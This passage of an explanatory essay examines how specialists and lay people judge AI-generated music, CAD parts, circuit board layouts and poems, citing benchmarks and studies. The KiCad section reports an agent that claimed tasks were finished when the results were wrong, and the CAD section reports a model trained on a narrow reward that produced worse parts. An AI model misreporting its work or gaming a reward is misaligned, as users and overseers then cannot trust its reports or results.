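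The classifier recognized the style in only 53 percent of the reference pieces, so it was unreliable, but the models still seem to have followed this part of the request poorly. A pianist who asked for strict, detached playing would notice if the performance was smooth and free instead. Someone who doesn't know the difference could enjoy the same performance and assume the model had done as asked.

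Harmony is harder to check in audio because there is no score to read. Most people notice a harsh clash between a tune and its accompaniment. A musician may also notice a chord that creates an expectation and never resolves it, or a song that drifts into a new key for no apparent reason. *YuE2* (2026) describes a song generator that addresses this by writing the melody and chords as a readable score before it produces any sound. The assembly-manual prototype described earlier also separates planning from output.

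The researchers tested whether the written score helps by generating songs with and without it and asking expert listeners to compare them. The experts preferred the song with a score in 49.3 percent of responses and the song without one in 34.6 percent, and the rest were ties. They also preferred the songs with a score for musicality. Writing the score first probably caused the difference, since the model, the requests and the number of attempts were the same, but it doesn't guarantee a better song.

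Expert listeners also compared *YuE2* with commercial song generators. They preferred it to Suno version 4.5 and were almost evenly divided between it and Suno version 5. The researchers selected each *YuE2* song from eight candidates, so a user who generates only one will probably get a somewhat worse result.

Sung vocals can have faults that don't appear in any score. A generated voice may blur a consonant, take a breath in the middle of a word or have a metallic ring on a long note. A singer or recording engineer may recognize these at once, but anybody who knows the language can notice a garbled word without musical training. In *YuE2*, the experts judged vocals and accompaniment separately as well as the whole song. On both they preferred a single network that composes and produces the sound over a design with a separate network for each job.

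If the harmony is wrong, a musician can change a chord in *YuE2*'s score and have the model perform the song again. *YuE2* reports that such edits changed the targeted melody or harmony and left most of the other musical content alone. Editing the score can't fix a blurred consonant, because the score doesn't specify how the singer pronounces the words.

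## What do engineers check in a generated part or circuit board?

Engineers check whether a generated part fits other parts and whether a generated circuit board works. A picture rarely shows either, so they open the design file, take measurements and try changing a dimension. For anything important, they also build and test a prototype.

### What a CAD model holds beyond its shape

The computer-aided design (CAD) programs engineers use usually store a solid part as a boundary representation, or B-rep, which lists its faces, edges and corners and records which of them meet. The wall of a drilled hole is one cylindrical face with an exact radius. Programs that only need to display an object often store a mesh of small flat triangles instead. The hole can look just as round on screen, but the file contains no cylinder, so an engineer can't simply select the hole and change its diameter.

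An editable CAD model also stores the steps used to build it, with their dimensions. A designer might draw a rectangle, stretch it into a plate and cut four holes. Constraints tie dimensions together, for example by keeping all four holes the same size. Tolerances set how far the finished part may differ from the drawing, because no machine drills a hole of exactly 5.5 mm. A part that fits into another also needs a clearance, a gap large enough for the parts to go together but small enough that the joint isn't loose.

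Design intent means the relationships between a part's features that must hold when somebody changes the part. Suppose a customer wants to lengthen a plate with four bolt holes by 20 mm. The holes should stay the same distance from the edges if they hold a lid that will grow with the plate, but the same distance apart if they hold a motor that isn't changing. A designer can build the CAD model either way, and the two versions look identical until somebody edits the length, so a demo that shows only the finished part can't show whether the design intent is right.

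### A plate with misplaced holes

A plate might be 100 mm long, 60 mm wide and 5 mm thick, with a 5.5 mm hole near each corner for an M5 bolt, which is 5 mm in diameter. The holes should be 80 mm apart along the length. An AI model reproduces the plate but puts each hole 1 mm too far outward, so they are 82 mm apart.

Researchers often score a generated part by intersection over union (IoU), which is the volume that the generated and correct parts share, divided by the volume that at least one of them fills. Identical parts score 1. The plate has the same thickness everywhere, so areas give the same ratio as volumes. Seen from above, the correct plate has 5,905 mm² of material. Each misplaced hole removes 5.5 mm² that should be there and leaves 5.5 mm² that should not, or about 22 mm² of each for all four holes. The two plates share 5,905 − 22 = 5,883 mm² and together cover 5,905 + 22 = 5,927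 mm². The IoU is therefore 5,883 / 5,927, or about 0.993, and the generated plate has exactly the correct volume.

The plate is still useless if the bolts screw into a machine whose holes are 80 mm apart. A 5 mm bolt in a 5.5 mm hole has 0.25 mm to spare on each side, and these holes are off by 1 mm. Sliding the plate doesn't help, because the holes at the two ends have moved in opposite directions. If all four had moved 1 mm the same way, the IoU would still be 0.993, but the plate would bolt on 1 mm out of place.

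Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *DrawScore* why such scores hide small errors. The effect of a misplaced or missing feature on IoU shrinks with the cube of the feature's size. They confirmed this by deleting blind holes (ones that don't go all the way through) of several sizes from a part. Halving the hole's radius and depth cut the effect to about an eighth.

The alternative, DrawScore, follows the way engineers check finished work. An engineer projects the CAD model into front, top and side drawings and compares their lines with those of the original drawings. DrawScore does this automatically, and halving the size of an error only halves its effect on the score. In the top view of the plate, the four circles make up about 18 percent of the total line length, although the missing material is only about 0.4 percent of the volume. A rough calculation gives the faulty plate a DrawScore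 of about 0.92.

In a similar test, Chen and colleagues moved a part's bolt holes by 0.9 mm. A score that compares surfaces stayed at 100 percent because every point was still within its tolerance, but DrawScore fell to 95.9 percent.

They then scored 1,188 parts generated by existing AI systems. Of the 1,007 parts with an IoU of at least 0.95, 190 had a DrawScore below 0.95. Of the 827 parts with a DrawScore of at least 0.95, only 10 had an IoU below 0.95. The AI systems usually got the bulk of the part right and made their remaining mistakes in small features. Neither score measures whether a bolt will fit, which depends on the size of the error relative to the clearance. DrawScore can also miss mistakes in internal cavities, which appear in the three standard views only as overlapping hidden lines.

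Developers also use scores to train AI models, so a poorly chosen score can make the models worse. Chen and colleagues rewarded a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, only for code that ran and produced a valid solid. The share of valid outputs rose from 75.2 to 86.9 percent, but the parts matched the correct surfaces and drawings less well than before. Rewarding the model for its DrawScore instead raised the valid share to 89.5 percent and improved the match on every measure.

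### GPT-6 Astra on parts from engineering practice

In October 2026, Zou, Shen and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on cases from real engineering work (*Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*). Astra ran at its highest reasoning setting and could execute code, inspect its results and revise them. The researchers then checked the outputs separately.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
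| Name the type of part, given ten choices | 12 of 12 correct |
| Identify holes, slots and other machined features | 3 of 6 parts fully correct |
| Build a CAD model from engineering drawings | Every component a valid solid in 6 of 8 cases |
| Build one from a written description | 12 of 12 met the listed requirements, and 11 were valid solids |
| Build one from pictures without dimensions | 6 of 6 made of valid solids, but with errors in size and local shape |
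| Rebuild an existing part in editable form | 6 of 11 valid, of which 4 passed all ten edits |

A valid solid is only a starting point for engineering use. Its surface is closed and doesn't cross itself. Without such a surface, a program can't reliably determine which side is material.

Astra did best at recognizing whole parts. It made one mistake in additional tests, when the researchers withheld the list of choices and switched off web search. It called a quick-disconnect coupling, which joins two pipes or hoses, a one-way valve. Astra had found the spring and valve inside the coupling but mistook the purpose of that mechanism for the purpose of the whole device.

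All 12 designs generated from written descriptions met their listed requirements, but some had gaps where pieces should have joined, or drive components that nothing held in place, so they couldn't transmit motion. Nobody had listed joined pieces or secured components as requirements, probably because an engineer would take them for granted. The repair advice discussed earlier similarly left out checks that a technician would already have made.

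Astra had more difficulty making components fit together than getting their shapes right. Three of the drawing cases involved several components that had to be assembled. Astra produced one set that could be assembled, one whose components overlapped, and one that could not be assembled because structures were missing and dimensions were wrong.

To test design intent, Zou and colleagues changed one dimension at a time in the six valid editable CAD models. Of 60 changes, 52 (87 percent) worked. In one failure, making a housing deeper added material that closed its holes. The holes were in the right place before the edit, so a picture of the original would not have revealed the problem. The success rate leaves out the five CAD models that were invalid before any editing. Only four of all 11 were valid and survived every change.

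Evaluating its own work helped Astra, but not consistently. It added missing features and moved misplaced components, averaging four rounds on the written descriptions. Across all the tests, though, errors often rose and fell between revisions because fixing one feature could disturb another. The longest run took 3 hours and 41 minutes.

The samples are small, and no engineer did the same tasks for comparison, so the results don't show whether Astra makes more mistakes than a person would. The laboratory also develops CAD software. Still, the researchers found Astra useful in early design work and concluded that a professional needs to check both the finished part and how it responds to changes.

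### Furniture that has to fit together

*MUSE* (Dong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on 106 designs, including chairs, tables and business card holders. Each design comes with a description of its intended use, its manufacturing method, its components and how they join. The AI model gets one attempt to write a program that builds the design. Software then checks whether the program runs, whether the solids are valid and don't overlap, and whether the right components and joints are present. Another AI model then looks at drawings of the result and judges whether the design would work.

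| AI model | Program runs | Valid geometry | Passes every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.8% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.1% | 56.6% | 22.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 58.5% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.4% | 66.0% | 34.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.1% | 89.6% | 57.5% |

Astra's programs ran for 105 of the 106 designs, and 61 of those designs passed every check. The other 44 failed at least one, but a person who only saw the program finish would not have known.

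The table also shows how quickly results go out of date. GPT-5.5 failed about two thirds of the designs, and Astra failed fewer than half. Some of that improvement could come from the test set-up. All the models received the same descriptions, but Astra ran through OpenAI's coding tool Codex and the others ran through a different service.

Choosing the right type of joint doesn't guarantee a good fit. In the joints Dong and colleagues could measure, Astra's clearances differed from the intended values by 0.33 mm on average. For comparison, the M5 bolt has a total of 0.5 mm to spare in its hole. GPT-5.5 was second best at choosing the type of joint but had the largest average clearance error, 0.48 mm. MiniMax M2.7 had the smallest, 0.20 mm, but its programs ran for fewer than a fifth of the designs, so its average covers only the few joints that could be measured, which may have been simple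 ones.

Nobody has manufactured or assembled the reference designs. The software also doesn't check the order of assembly, so a chair could pass even if one leg blocked the only way to insert another. An AI judge can't determine from drawings whether a chair will hold a person's weight. The 57.5 percent is therefore the share of designs in which these checks found no fault, and the share that would work as furniture could be lower.

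### When experts judge CAD models

Some requests have many correct answers, so comparing the result with a single reference part is unfair. *Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTESTS* (Mallis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses small programs, called CADTests, that check individual requirements. For a disk with four holes, one test might check that the design is a single solid and another that it has the right number of cylindrical faces. In one case, the tests caught holes so close to the edge that they had become open slots.

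An AI model wrote the tests, so the researchers tried them on deliberately broken designs. The tests caught 79 percent of the broken designs made from detailed requests and 73 percent of those made from brief ones, so a design that passes can still be wrong.

The researchers also asked five expert annotators to judge 125 generated CAD models. The annotators opened each model in a CAD program and marked yes or no for whether it met every stated requirement. They were supposed to ignore anything the request left open. Their agreement was 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A majority accepted 98 of the 125 models.

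The annotators may have agreed only moderately about correctness because the requests were often vague. One request in the benchmark was for a cut "approximately 1/4th the length and diameter" of a cylinder, and two careful people could disagree about how far from a quarter is too far. The annotators were postgraduate researchers with experience in computer vision and CAD research, so the figure doesn't show how closely practising engineers would agree.

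CADTests matched the majority verdict better than the usual scores did. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected design, the accepted design satisfies a larger share of the requirements about 85 percent of the time. A common measure of the distance between surfaces ranks the pair correctly 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The best system in the study used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote and ran tests while it worked. It met every tested requirement for 62.5 percent of detailed requests and 81 percent of brief ones. That model dates from early 2026, and later models may well do better.

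*Text2CAD-Bench* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) also became outdated quickly. Published in May 2026, it presented 600 examples of single parts and tested models including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. When given descriptions of a part's appearance, GPT-5.2 failed to produce valid geometry for 11 percent of the simplest parts and 68 percent of the most complex ones, even with retries. Many of the complex parts had curved surfaces or shapes made by sweeping an outline along a path.

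Text2CAD, a specialized model, failed to produce valid output for only 2 percent of the same complex parts. But its valid outputs had an average IoU of 0.04, which means they barely overlapped with the requested parts. A demo that showed only whether the code ran would have made Text2CAD look far better than GPT-5.2.

Producing code that runs is no longer the main obstacle for the best models, as Astra's 99 percent in MUSE shows. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also reports a score of 95.9 percent on BenchCAD, a test of writing CAD code, up from 83.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests use different parts from *Text2CAD-Bench*, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Even Astra struggles with complex surfaces. When Zou and colleagues asked it to rebuild curved parts, it often approximated smooth surfaces with flat steps.

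### A "manufacturable" circuit board

OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026 with several videos of it operating other companies' software. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI said Astra could lay out a printed circuit board in KiCad, a free program for designing electronics. The launch announcement presents electrical engineering, game development and office work as examples of what Astra can do on a computer.

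Designing a board has two main stages. The engineer first draws a schematic, a diagram of the components and the connections between their pins. In the second stage, layout, the engineer places the components and routes the copper tracks, or traces, that connect them. In the demo, Astra started with a finished schematic and did the layout.

Quilter's *Can LLMs Design PCBs?* (2026) describes the video as a 15-second version of a run that took 2 minutes and 54 seconds, and quotes OpenAI as calling the result a "manufacturable PCB" (printed circuit board). Quilter sells its own AI software for board layout, so it benefits if readers doubt Astra. But OpenAI's announcement also describes its clips as edited excerpts and gives no success rate for circuit boards.

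"Manufacturable" is a weaker claim than it may sound, because a layout has to meet three conditions and a board can meet the first two and still not work.

1. Copper connects every pair of pins that the schematic joins.
2. The layout passes its design-rule check, in which software looks for faults such as traces that are too thin or too close together. The rules usually reflect what the factory can make.
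3. The finished board does what the circuit is supposed to do.

KiCad can check the first two automatically. The third depends on how electricity behaves in the copper and the insulation around it, which the schematic doesn't show.

Engineers check a circuit board's return paths, for example. Current that flows along a trace has to get back to its source, usually through a sheet of copper called the ground plane. At high frequencies, most of it returns directly underneath the trace. If the plane has a gap there, the current has to go around it, and the resulting loop emits interference and picks it up from elsewhere. The pins are still connected, and the board may still pass an ordinary design-rule check.

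Impedance also matters for fast signals. A trace's impedance is the ratio of voltage to current for a signal travelling along it, and it depends on the trace's width and its distance from the ground plane. If the impedance changes from Z₁ to Z₂, a fraction (Z₂ − Z₁) / (Z₂ + Z₁) of the voltage reflects towards the source. For example, a change from 50 to 75 ohms reflects 25/125, or 20 percent. The receiving chip may then misread the signal.

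Traces can also interfere with each other. If a trace carrying a fast clock signal runs beside one from a microphone, some of the clock signal can end up in the recording. This can happen even when the traces are far enough apart for the factory to make the board.

How much the layout matters depends on the board. A few lights and a switch will work with almost any layout that connects the right pins, while a fast memory chip may not. A factory could make either board, so OpenAI's description, "manufacturable", can be accurate even if the board fails. A viewer who doesn't design electronics could easily take the word to mean that the board is ready to use.

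### What the electronics benchmarks measure

News coverage of the demo cited Astra's score of 69.3 percent, plus or minus 10 points, on EEBench. As Quilter points out, that test doesn't cover layout. Its 13 tasks involve designing analogue and digital circuits, which software evaluates by simulation. Technical performance makes up 65 percent of the score, and the cost of the design the rest. The result is some evidence of Astra's ability to design a circuit, but the circuit in the demo had already been designed when the demo began.

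EEBench comes from atopile, which makes a tool that lets AI agents design boards by writing code. Atopile argues that AI models have more knowledge of electronics than is evident when they use ordinary design programs, a conclusion that favours its product. Quilter acknowledges that it, too, published its own test results.

*EDA Bench* is closer to the demo, with 35 tasks in which an AI agent has to use KiCad to recreate a board from a public hardware project. It tests whether the board would have the required electrical behaviour. According to the paper, an agent can produce a board that looks plausible, or a file that opens without errors, even though the circuit would not work as intended.

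Shortly before Astra's launch, AI agents struggled even to operate KiCad. In June 2026, Snorkel AI's *Cua-Bench* reported that a leading agent completed 4 of 25 schematic-editing tasks. All four involved changing one component in an existing schematic, and the agent failed all 16 tasks that required building one from scratch. In five of the failures, it said it had finished when the result was wrong. Snorkel AI sells data for training and testing AI models, so it gains from showing where they fail. The tasks also differ from Astra's, but given these results, completing a layout in KiCad at all was an achievement.

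### How engineers responded

Engineers began discussing the video on KiCad's user forum within a day. Quilter's account of the thread quotes both critics and supporters, though Quilter chose the comments.

Several critics objected that routing was the easier part of the job. Programs called autorouters have drawn traces since the 1970s, and one commenter argued that they have done so acceptably for thirty years when the components are well placed. Placing components well requires understanding the circuit, for example to keep a noisy power supply away from a sensitive input. Astra also placed the components, so it did more than a traditional autorouter, but a short video can't show whether it placed them well.

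Others doubted that AI models would learn board layout as they have learned programming. Most professional board designs are company secrets, so public examples come disproportionately from hobbyists. Mistakes also take longer to discover, because somebody has to manufacture and assemble the board before testing it.

Supporters replied that AI models can already explain high-speed layout and find flaws in a picture of a board. One thought that current tools left the models "trying to build a PCB blindfolded and handcuffed", and that they would do much better if they could call on simulators and other specialized programs. Critics answered that reciting the theory is different from applying it to a layout. The person who started the thread, who already used AI models with KiCad, called them "moderately good at PCB design but still very bad with high frequency signals".

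Commenters on the electronics site Hackaday had a similar range of reactions. One had sent three fairly simple AI-designed boards to a factory, and all three worked the first time. The commenter had used Anthropic's Claude Fable, not Astra, and said that boards designed by hand usually needed at least one revision. This is better evidence than a video because someone built and tried the boards, but people whose boards failed may have been less likely to comment.

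A professional in the same discussion was thinking about faults that appear a year after a product goes on sale, when the company may have to explain itself to customers or even in court. A hobbyist with a dead board has lost some money and a few weeks, so the two can reasonably disagree about whether the same layout is good enough.

Some users are cautious because they have seen AI models make mistakes in their own field. In *LLMs and KiCad*, a discussion on a guitar pedal builders' forum, a professional software engineer described finding invented facts and sloppy work in software written by AI. The engineer couldn't check its circuits the same way and assumed they contained about as many mistakes, but still found the AI model very useful.

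## Why do poets and general readers disagree about generated poems?

Readers can check a poem for a few faults, such as a missing syllable, but most arguments about a poem are about whether it is good, which nobody can test the way an engineer tests a circuit board. Trained and untrained readers disagreed about which poems were good long before computers wrote any.

### Unsigned poems before language models

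In *Practical Criticism*, Richards (1929), a university lecturer, described an experiment with audiences at Cambridge and elsewhere. He handed out printed poems without the poets' names and gave people a week to write anonymous comments. Most were undergraduates studying English, and few gave any poem fewer than four separate readings.

Richards later estimated how many of the comments were favourable. These are six of the 13 poems:

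| Poem | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| J. D. C. Pellew, "The Temple" | 54% | 31% |
| G. A. Studdert Kennedy, from *More Rough Rhymes of a Padre* | 53% | 42% |
| Gerard Manley Hopkins, "Spring and Fall" | 31% | 59% |
| John Donne, a holy sonnet | 30% | 42% |
| D. H. Lawrence, "Piano" | 19% | 66% |
| Henry Wadsworth Longfellow, "In the Churchyard at Cambridge" | 5% | 92% |

Richards warned against relying on these figures, because people liked or disliked the poems for such different reasons. About 40 percent of the audience also handed in nothing. Still, few critics today would put Pellew and Studdert Kennedy above Donne and Hopkins. Studdert Kennedy wouldn't have either. He let Richards use his poem and remarked that no criticism could be harsher than his own.

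Richards thought the fundamental difficulty was making out what a poem means. That fits Donne and Hopkins, whose sentences are hard to follow at first, but not "Piano", which is easy to follow and which some of the students distrusted as sentimental.

These students had some training, so the experiment did not compare experts with lay judges. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) made that comparison in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*. They had 205 college students each spend about ten minutes writing a haiku on a science fiction theme. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated the poems for creativity from 1 to 6, working alone and without a list of criteria.

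The poets gave the poems an average rating of 3.09, and the students gave them 4.47. Poets usually read better poems than these, so higher standards may explain their lower ratings. The correlation between the two groups' ratings was only 0.22, so they also disagreed about which poems were best, which higher standards can't explain.

As a group, the students had a consistent taste that differed from the poets' taste. A panel of ten students would have been fairly inconsistent, with a reliability of 0.58 against 0.80 for ten poets, but the average of all 106 students had a reliability of 0.94.

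The student figures contain some error, since the highest average for a poem is given as 6.88 on a scale that stops at 6. Prize-winning poets may also be the wrong experts to judge haiku that beginners wrote in ten minutes. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that creative writing teachers might be better. *Beyond New and Appropriate*, a later review by Kaufman and Baer (2012), proposes "quasi-experts", people with some knowledge of a field, as a possible compromise.

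Non-experts' ratings also differ from editors' decisions. *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (Sawicki, Grzes and colleagues, 2025) ranked 90 poems by where they had appeared. The best set of non-expert ratings had a correlation of 0.38 with that ranking. The language model Claude 3 Opus reached 0.87, though it may have seen some of the published poems in training.

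### ChatGPT against ten poets

In November 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery of the University of Pittsburgh published *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*. The paper describes two experiments with ChatGPT-3.5, which was already two years old.

The ten human poets ranged from Geoffrey Chaucer, in the fourteenth century, to Dorothea Lasky, in the twenty-first. The other eight were Shakespeare, Byron, Samuel Butler, Emily Dickinson, Walt Whitman, Sylvia Plath, Allen Ginsberg and T. S. Eliot. Porter and Machery took five fairly short poems by each. Davis (2024) says in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* that they avoided the most famous ones. For each poet they gave ChatGPT the prompt "Write a short poem in the style of", followed by the name. They kept the first five results whatever their quality, whereas the outputs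 in most demos are picked for being the best.

In the first experiment, 1,634 people each read five poems by one poet and five imitations, in random order, and guessed which were which. The Decoder reported that 46.6 percent of their 16,340 judgements were correct, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. With so many judgements, the shortfall is probably not due to bad luck. The participants seem to have relied on misleading signs of machine writing.

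In the second experiment, 696 other people read ten poems and rated them on 14 qualities, including beauty, rhythm and originality. Porter and Machery told one third that people had written the poems, one third that AI had, and the rest nothing about who wrote them. Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?* reports that the labels affected the ratings, but that even people who were told nothing rated the AI poems higher on average.

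Porter and Machery think readers preferred the machine poems partly because they were easier to understand. The imitation of Plath, for example, is openly sad in every stanza, so readers don't have to work out the mood. In the first experiment, participants explaining their guesses more often complained that a poem made no sense when a human had written it, and some apparently mistook its difficulty for a computer's incoherence. One wrote that a human poem did not "COME FROM SOMEONE THAT HAS FEELINGS". Smithsonian magazine connects the remark with Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript", the poem that participants most often mistook for AI, while Pitt Magazine's *If ChatGPT wrote this poem, would you like it more?* attributes it to a reader of Ginsberg.

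A literature review in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) describes a 2018 test in which 1,000 crowd workers and one expert judged poems by a system called Deepspeare. The machine poems did better on rhyme and metre, while the human poems did better on emotion and readability. By 2024, machine poems were more readable than the human ones, although the two tests used different human poems.

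### One line from an imitation of Dickinson

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, downloaded all the poems and found ChatGPT's banal. He also lists lines that seem meaningless or inept, such as "And felt the world amass," from an imitation of Dickinson in which the speaker watches a bird hop along the grass.

The metre of "and FELT the WORLD aMASS" is regular, with three pairs of an unstressed and a stressed syllable. The word choice is odd because people normally amass something, such as money or evidence. The verb can be used without an object, and Davis found a line in which Dante Gabriel Rossetti uses it that way to describe the sky, where clouds scatter and gather. But it is hard to say what the world would gather, or where, and the rest of the stanza doesn't help. The word is probably there because it rhymes with "grass".

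A steady beat, a rhyme and a vague feeling of wonder may be enough for someone reading quickly. Dickinson's own poem with nearly the same first line is stranger and easier to picture. Her bird bites a worm in half and eats it raw. She also rhymes "crumb" with "home", a near rhyme. Porter has said that Dickinson sometimes broke a rhyme scheme on purpose and that the imitations never did.

Davis then counted such features across the collection. One supposed imitation of Chaucer was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales* with a few lines missing. Of the other 49 poems, 47 had a regular alternating beat and 42 were in four-line stanzas, nearly always with one of two simple rhyme schemes. Whitman is famous for long unrhymed lines, but ChatGPT made its imitations of him rhyme, so anyone who knew his work could have spotted them.

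Davis used these counts to make a rule that classes a poem as ChatGPT's if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a series of four-line stanzas that rhyme AABB or ABAB. The rule is right about 88 percent of the time for both the machine poems and the human ones. It correctly classes 85 percent of the 702 poems in an anthology as human. Davis devised it after seeing the poems, so it might do worse on new machine poems, and a user could defeat it by asking for free verse. But it shows that "indistinguishable" in the paper's title is too strong, because the poems were easy to tell apart even though these readers didn't know how. Davis expects they would have scored very high after seeing five examples of each kind.

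### Which objections affect the study

Jen Benka, a poet and former president of the Academy of American Poets, raises different objections in Literary Hub. All ten poets in the study are white, and seven were born in the nineteenth century or earlier. Porter and Machery took the texts from a website whose anonymous owners don't promise accuracy, and Lasky, one of the ten poets, isn't on the site. Benka also objects to the assumption that human poetry is difficult.

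The choice of poets matters. Four of the five real Chaucer poems were in Middle English, which most people can't read without help. Davis suspects that poems by Longfellow, Rudyard Kipling or Dorothy Parker would have been more popular. That is plausible, though the 5 percent approval for Longfellow in Richards's experiment suggests that an accessible poet can still do badly.

Another problem is that rhyme, which Benka points out is easy to recognize, may have raised the ratings of the machine poems. The study can't separate a preference for ChatGPT's poems from a preference for poems that rhyme. Benka also argues that the chosen poets have distinctive styles that are easy to mimic, but Davis's counts suggest that ChatGPT mostly failed to mimic them. The unreliable website would matter if it had garbled the texts, but Benka gives no example of that.

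*Beauty Is Human* (2026), a reanalysis of the second experiment, gives details that raise further doubts. The five human poems were by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Lasky, and the five machine poems imitated the other five poets, so the experiment never compared a poet's work with an imitation of that poet. With five poems in each group, one very unpopular poem could also shift the average noticeably.

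The people who were told nothing about authorship also had reason to be suspicious. The consent page said the study was about perceptions of authorship, and after rating each poem they had to say whether a person or an AI program had written it. So from the second poem on, they knew that some might be AI-generated. If they suspected that the difficult poems were, as people in the first experiment did, they may have given the real poets' work lower ratings.

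Davis may be right that the machine poems are banal, and Benka may be right that a poem should come from someone's experience of life, but neither objection would change what the participants preferred. Davis accepts the explanation that the machine poems were easier, and thinks it may be perfectly reasonable to prefer a cheerful, shallow poem to a much better one by Whitman.

Benka also points out that the participants had little experience of poetry. About 90 percent read it a few times a year or less. Porter and Machery set out to test non-experts, so this limits their conclusions but doesn't invalidate the experiment. They can still claim that people who seldom read poetry, and who had no practice, couldn't pick out ChatGPT-3.5's imitations of these ten poets and, on average, liked five of its poems better than five by famous poets. The study doesn't show what poets would prefer. More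 experienced participants did no better at identifying the generated poems, but there were few of them.

Not all poets objected. Lasky, the only living poet in the study, told the Washington Post that it was "beautiful" if people had enjoyed a machine's poem more than a person's.

### Selecting poems without knowing poetry

Porter and Machery deliberately did not select among their generated poems, but the book *I Am Code* is a selection of poems generated by a language model. A small team filtered tens of thousands of attempts, according to the poet Joey Connolly in PN Review (2024). In their introduction, the editors admit, "We're not what you would call experts in poetry," and add that they studied it a bit at school.

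Selection can only improve a collection by the standards of whoever selects. If the editors' taste was as different from poets' taste as the students' was in Kaufman and colleagues' study, choosing from more attempts would have produced a book that the editors liked more but poets liked little better. Connolly found the book extremely boring and objected that the machine has feelings on one page and can't feel on another, and that lines such as "Like a fish, I sought my form" don't make sense.

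Connolly blames the training data. Most of the poetry online is by amateurs, so Connolly expects a language model's poems to resemble the average amateur poem. By a rough calculation, a model would need about thirty million books of good contemporary poetry to write such poems even at the level of a competent teenager. That estimate assumes that the English the model learns from other texts doesn't help. But an experiment with prose suggests that a few books can make a large difference.

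### Training a model on one author's books

In the study of literary imitation that Chakrabarty and Dhillon presented in 2026, the trained writers strongly preferred human passages as long as the models had only a prompt with 20 sample passages to work from. For the second test the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o separately for each of 30 living authors, in three steps:

1. They bought the author's books and cut them into passages of about 250 to 650 words.
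2. GPT-4o wrote a plain description of what happens in each passage.
3. They trained the model to turn each description back into the author's own words.

The model therefore practised the task it would be tested on, writing up given events in a particular author's style. The researchers excluded the author's original version of the test passage from the training material. On average, fine-tuning used 583 times as much text as the prompts did.

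Three writers or five lay judges compared each pair, and the majority decided. The table shows how often they chose the model's passage.

| Question | Model | Trained writers | Lay judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better written? | Prompted | 17.3% | 56.0% |
| Which is better written? | Fine-tuned | 62.2% | 68.9% |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | Prompted | 28.0% | 47.3% |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | Fine-tuned | 81.1% | 80.0% |

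After fine-tuning, the experts' votes on quality shifted 45 percentage points towards the model, while the lay judges' votes shifted 13. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that fine-tuning removed the clichés, awkward phrases and excessive ornament that the experts had used to recognize machine writing. These flaws had bothered lay judges less, so removing them changed fewer of their votes.

In one pair of passages imitating the novelist Marilynne Robinson, an expert and a lay judge both preferred the fine-tuned model's version to the trained writer's. The model wrote a sentence that begins "The wind was dying, the sun was sinking" and continues in the same pattern. The expert praised the rhythm of the repetition, and the lay judge called another line in the passage a beautiful image.

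Some of the shift may have other causes. The first test covered 50 authors and three models, while the second covered only 30 of those authors and one model. The experts may also not have read as they normally do. One admitted afterwards to "looking primarily for just readability", which is close to what Porter and Machery think their participants did.

The passages were all prose, either fiction or literary non-fiction, and only one of the 28 writers was on a poetry course. Fine-tuning might work as well for poems, but most poets write far fewer words than novelists, so a model would have less text to train on.

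### Tests of newer models

Several studies from 2026 tested poems from newer models in blind comparisons, but their judges were mostly students and well-read amateurs, not published poets. In most of the studies, the judges had to say who wrote a poem rather than whether it was good.

Poems by newer models are harder to detect. In *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (2026), readers tried to distinguish human haiku from haiku by six models. They were right 67 percent of the time for LLaMA-2, a model from 2023, and 49 percent for GPT-5.

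In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 humanities students and graduates read poems by established poets and by a model that had been through a kind of poetry workshop. They thought a person had written 54 percent of the human poems and 52 percent of the model's. The researchers chose 18 of the model's poems for variety, so this was not a test of its typical output.

Education in poetry didn't help readers much in telling human poems from machine ones in *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026). Four readers with more than ten years of schooling in classical Chinese poetry were right about 51 percent of the time. They took most of the poems for machine work rather than guessing at random, so they recognized between 67 and 76 percent of the machine poems but at most 21 percent of the human ones. Porter and Machery's participants had made the opposite mistake, taking machine poems for human ones.

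*Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026) comes a little closer to using experts. Five people with university training in Korean literature each ranked 40 sets of three poems by how naturally they read as human work. Each set had one poem by a person, one by GPT-5.2, and one by GPT-5.2 with guidance about form. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, the human poems averaged 48.8 points per judge, the guided poems 45.0 and the unguided ones 26.2. The difference between human and guided poems was not statistically significant. The judges agreed only modestly, and they were ranking how natural the poems seemed rather than how good they were.

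In *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (2025), two scholars of classical Chinese poetry scored the quality of 150 poems by three models, Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma. Language models acting as judges had rated the three about equally, but the scholars put Qwen well ahead and found serious metrical faults in Gemma's poems that the model judges had not penalized. Traditional forms of this verse have fixed patterns of tones and rhymes, so a scholar can point to the wrong syllable. The study had no lay judges, but a reader who doesn't know the patterns would have had little chance of noticing the faults.

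## Why do the builders of a model miss errors that specialists see?

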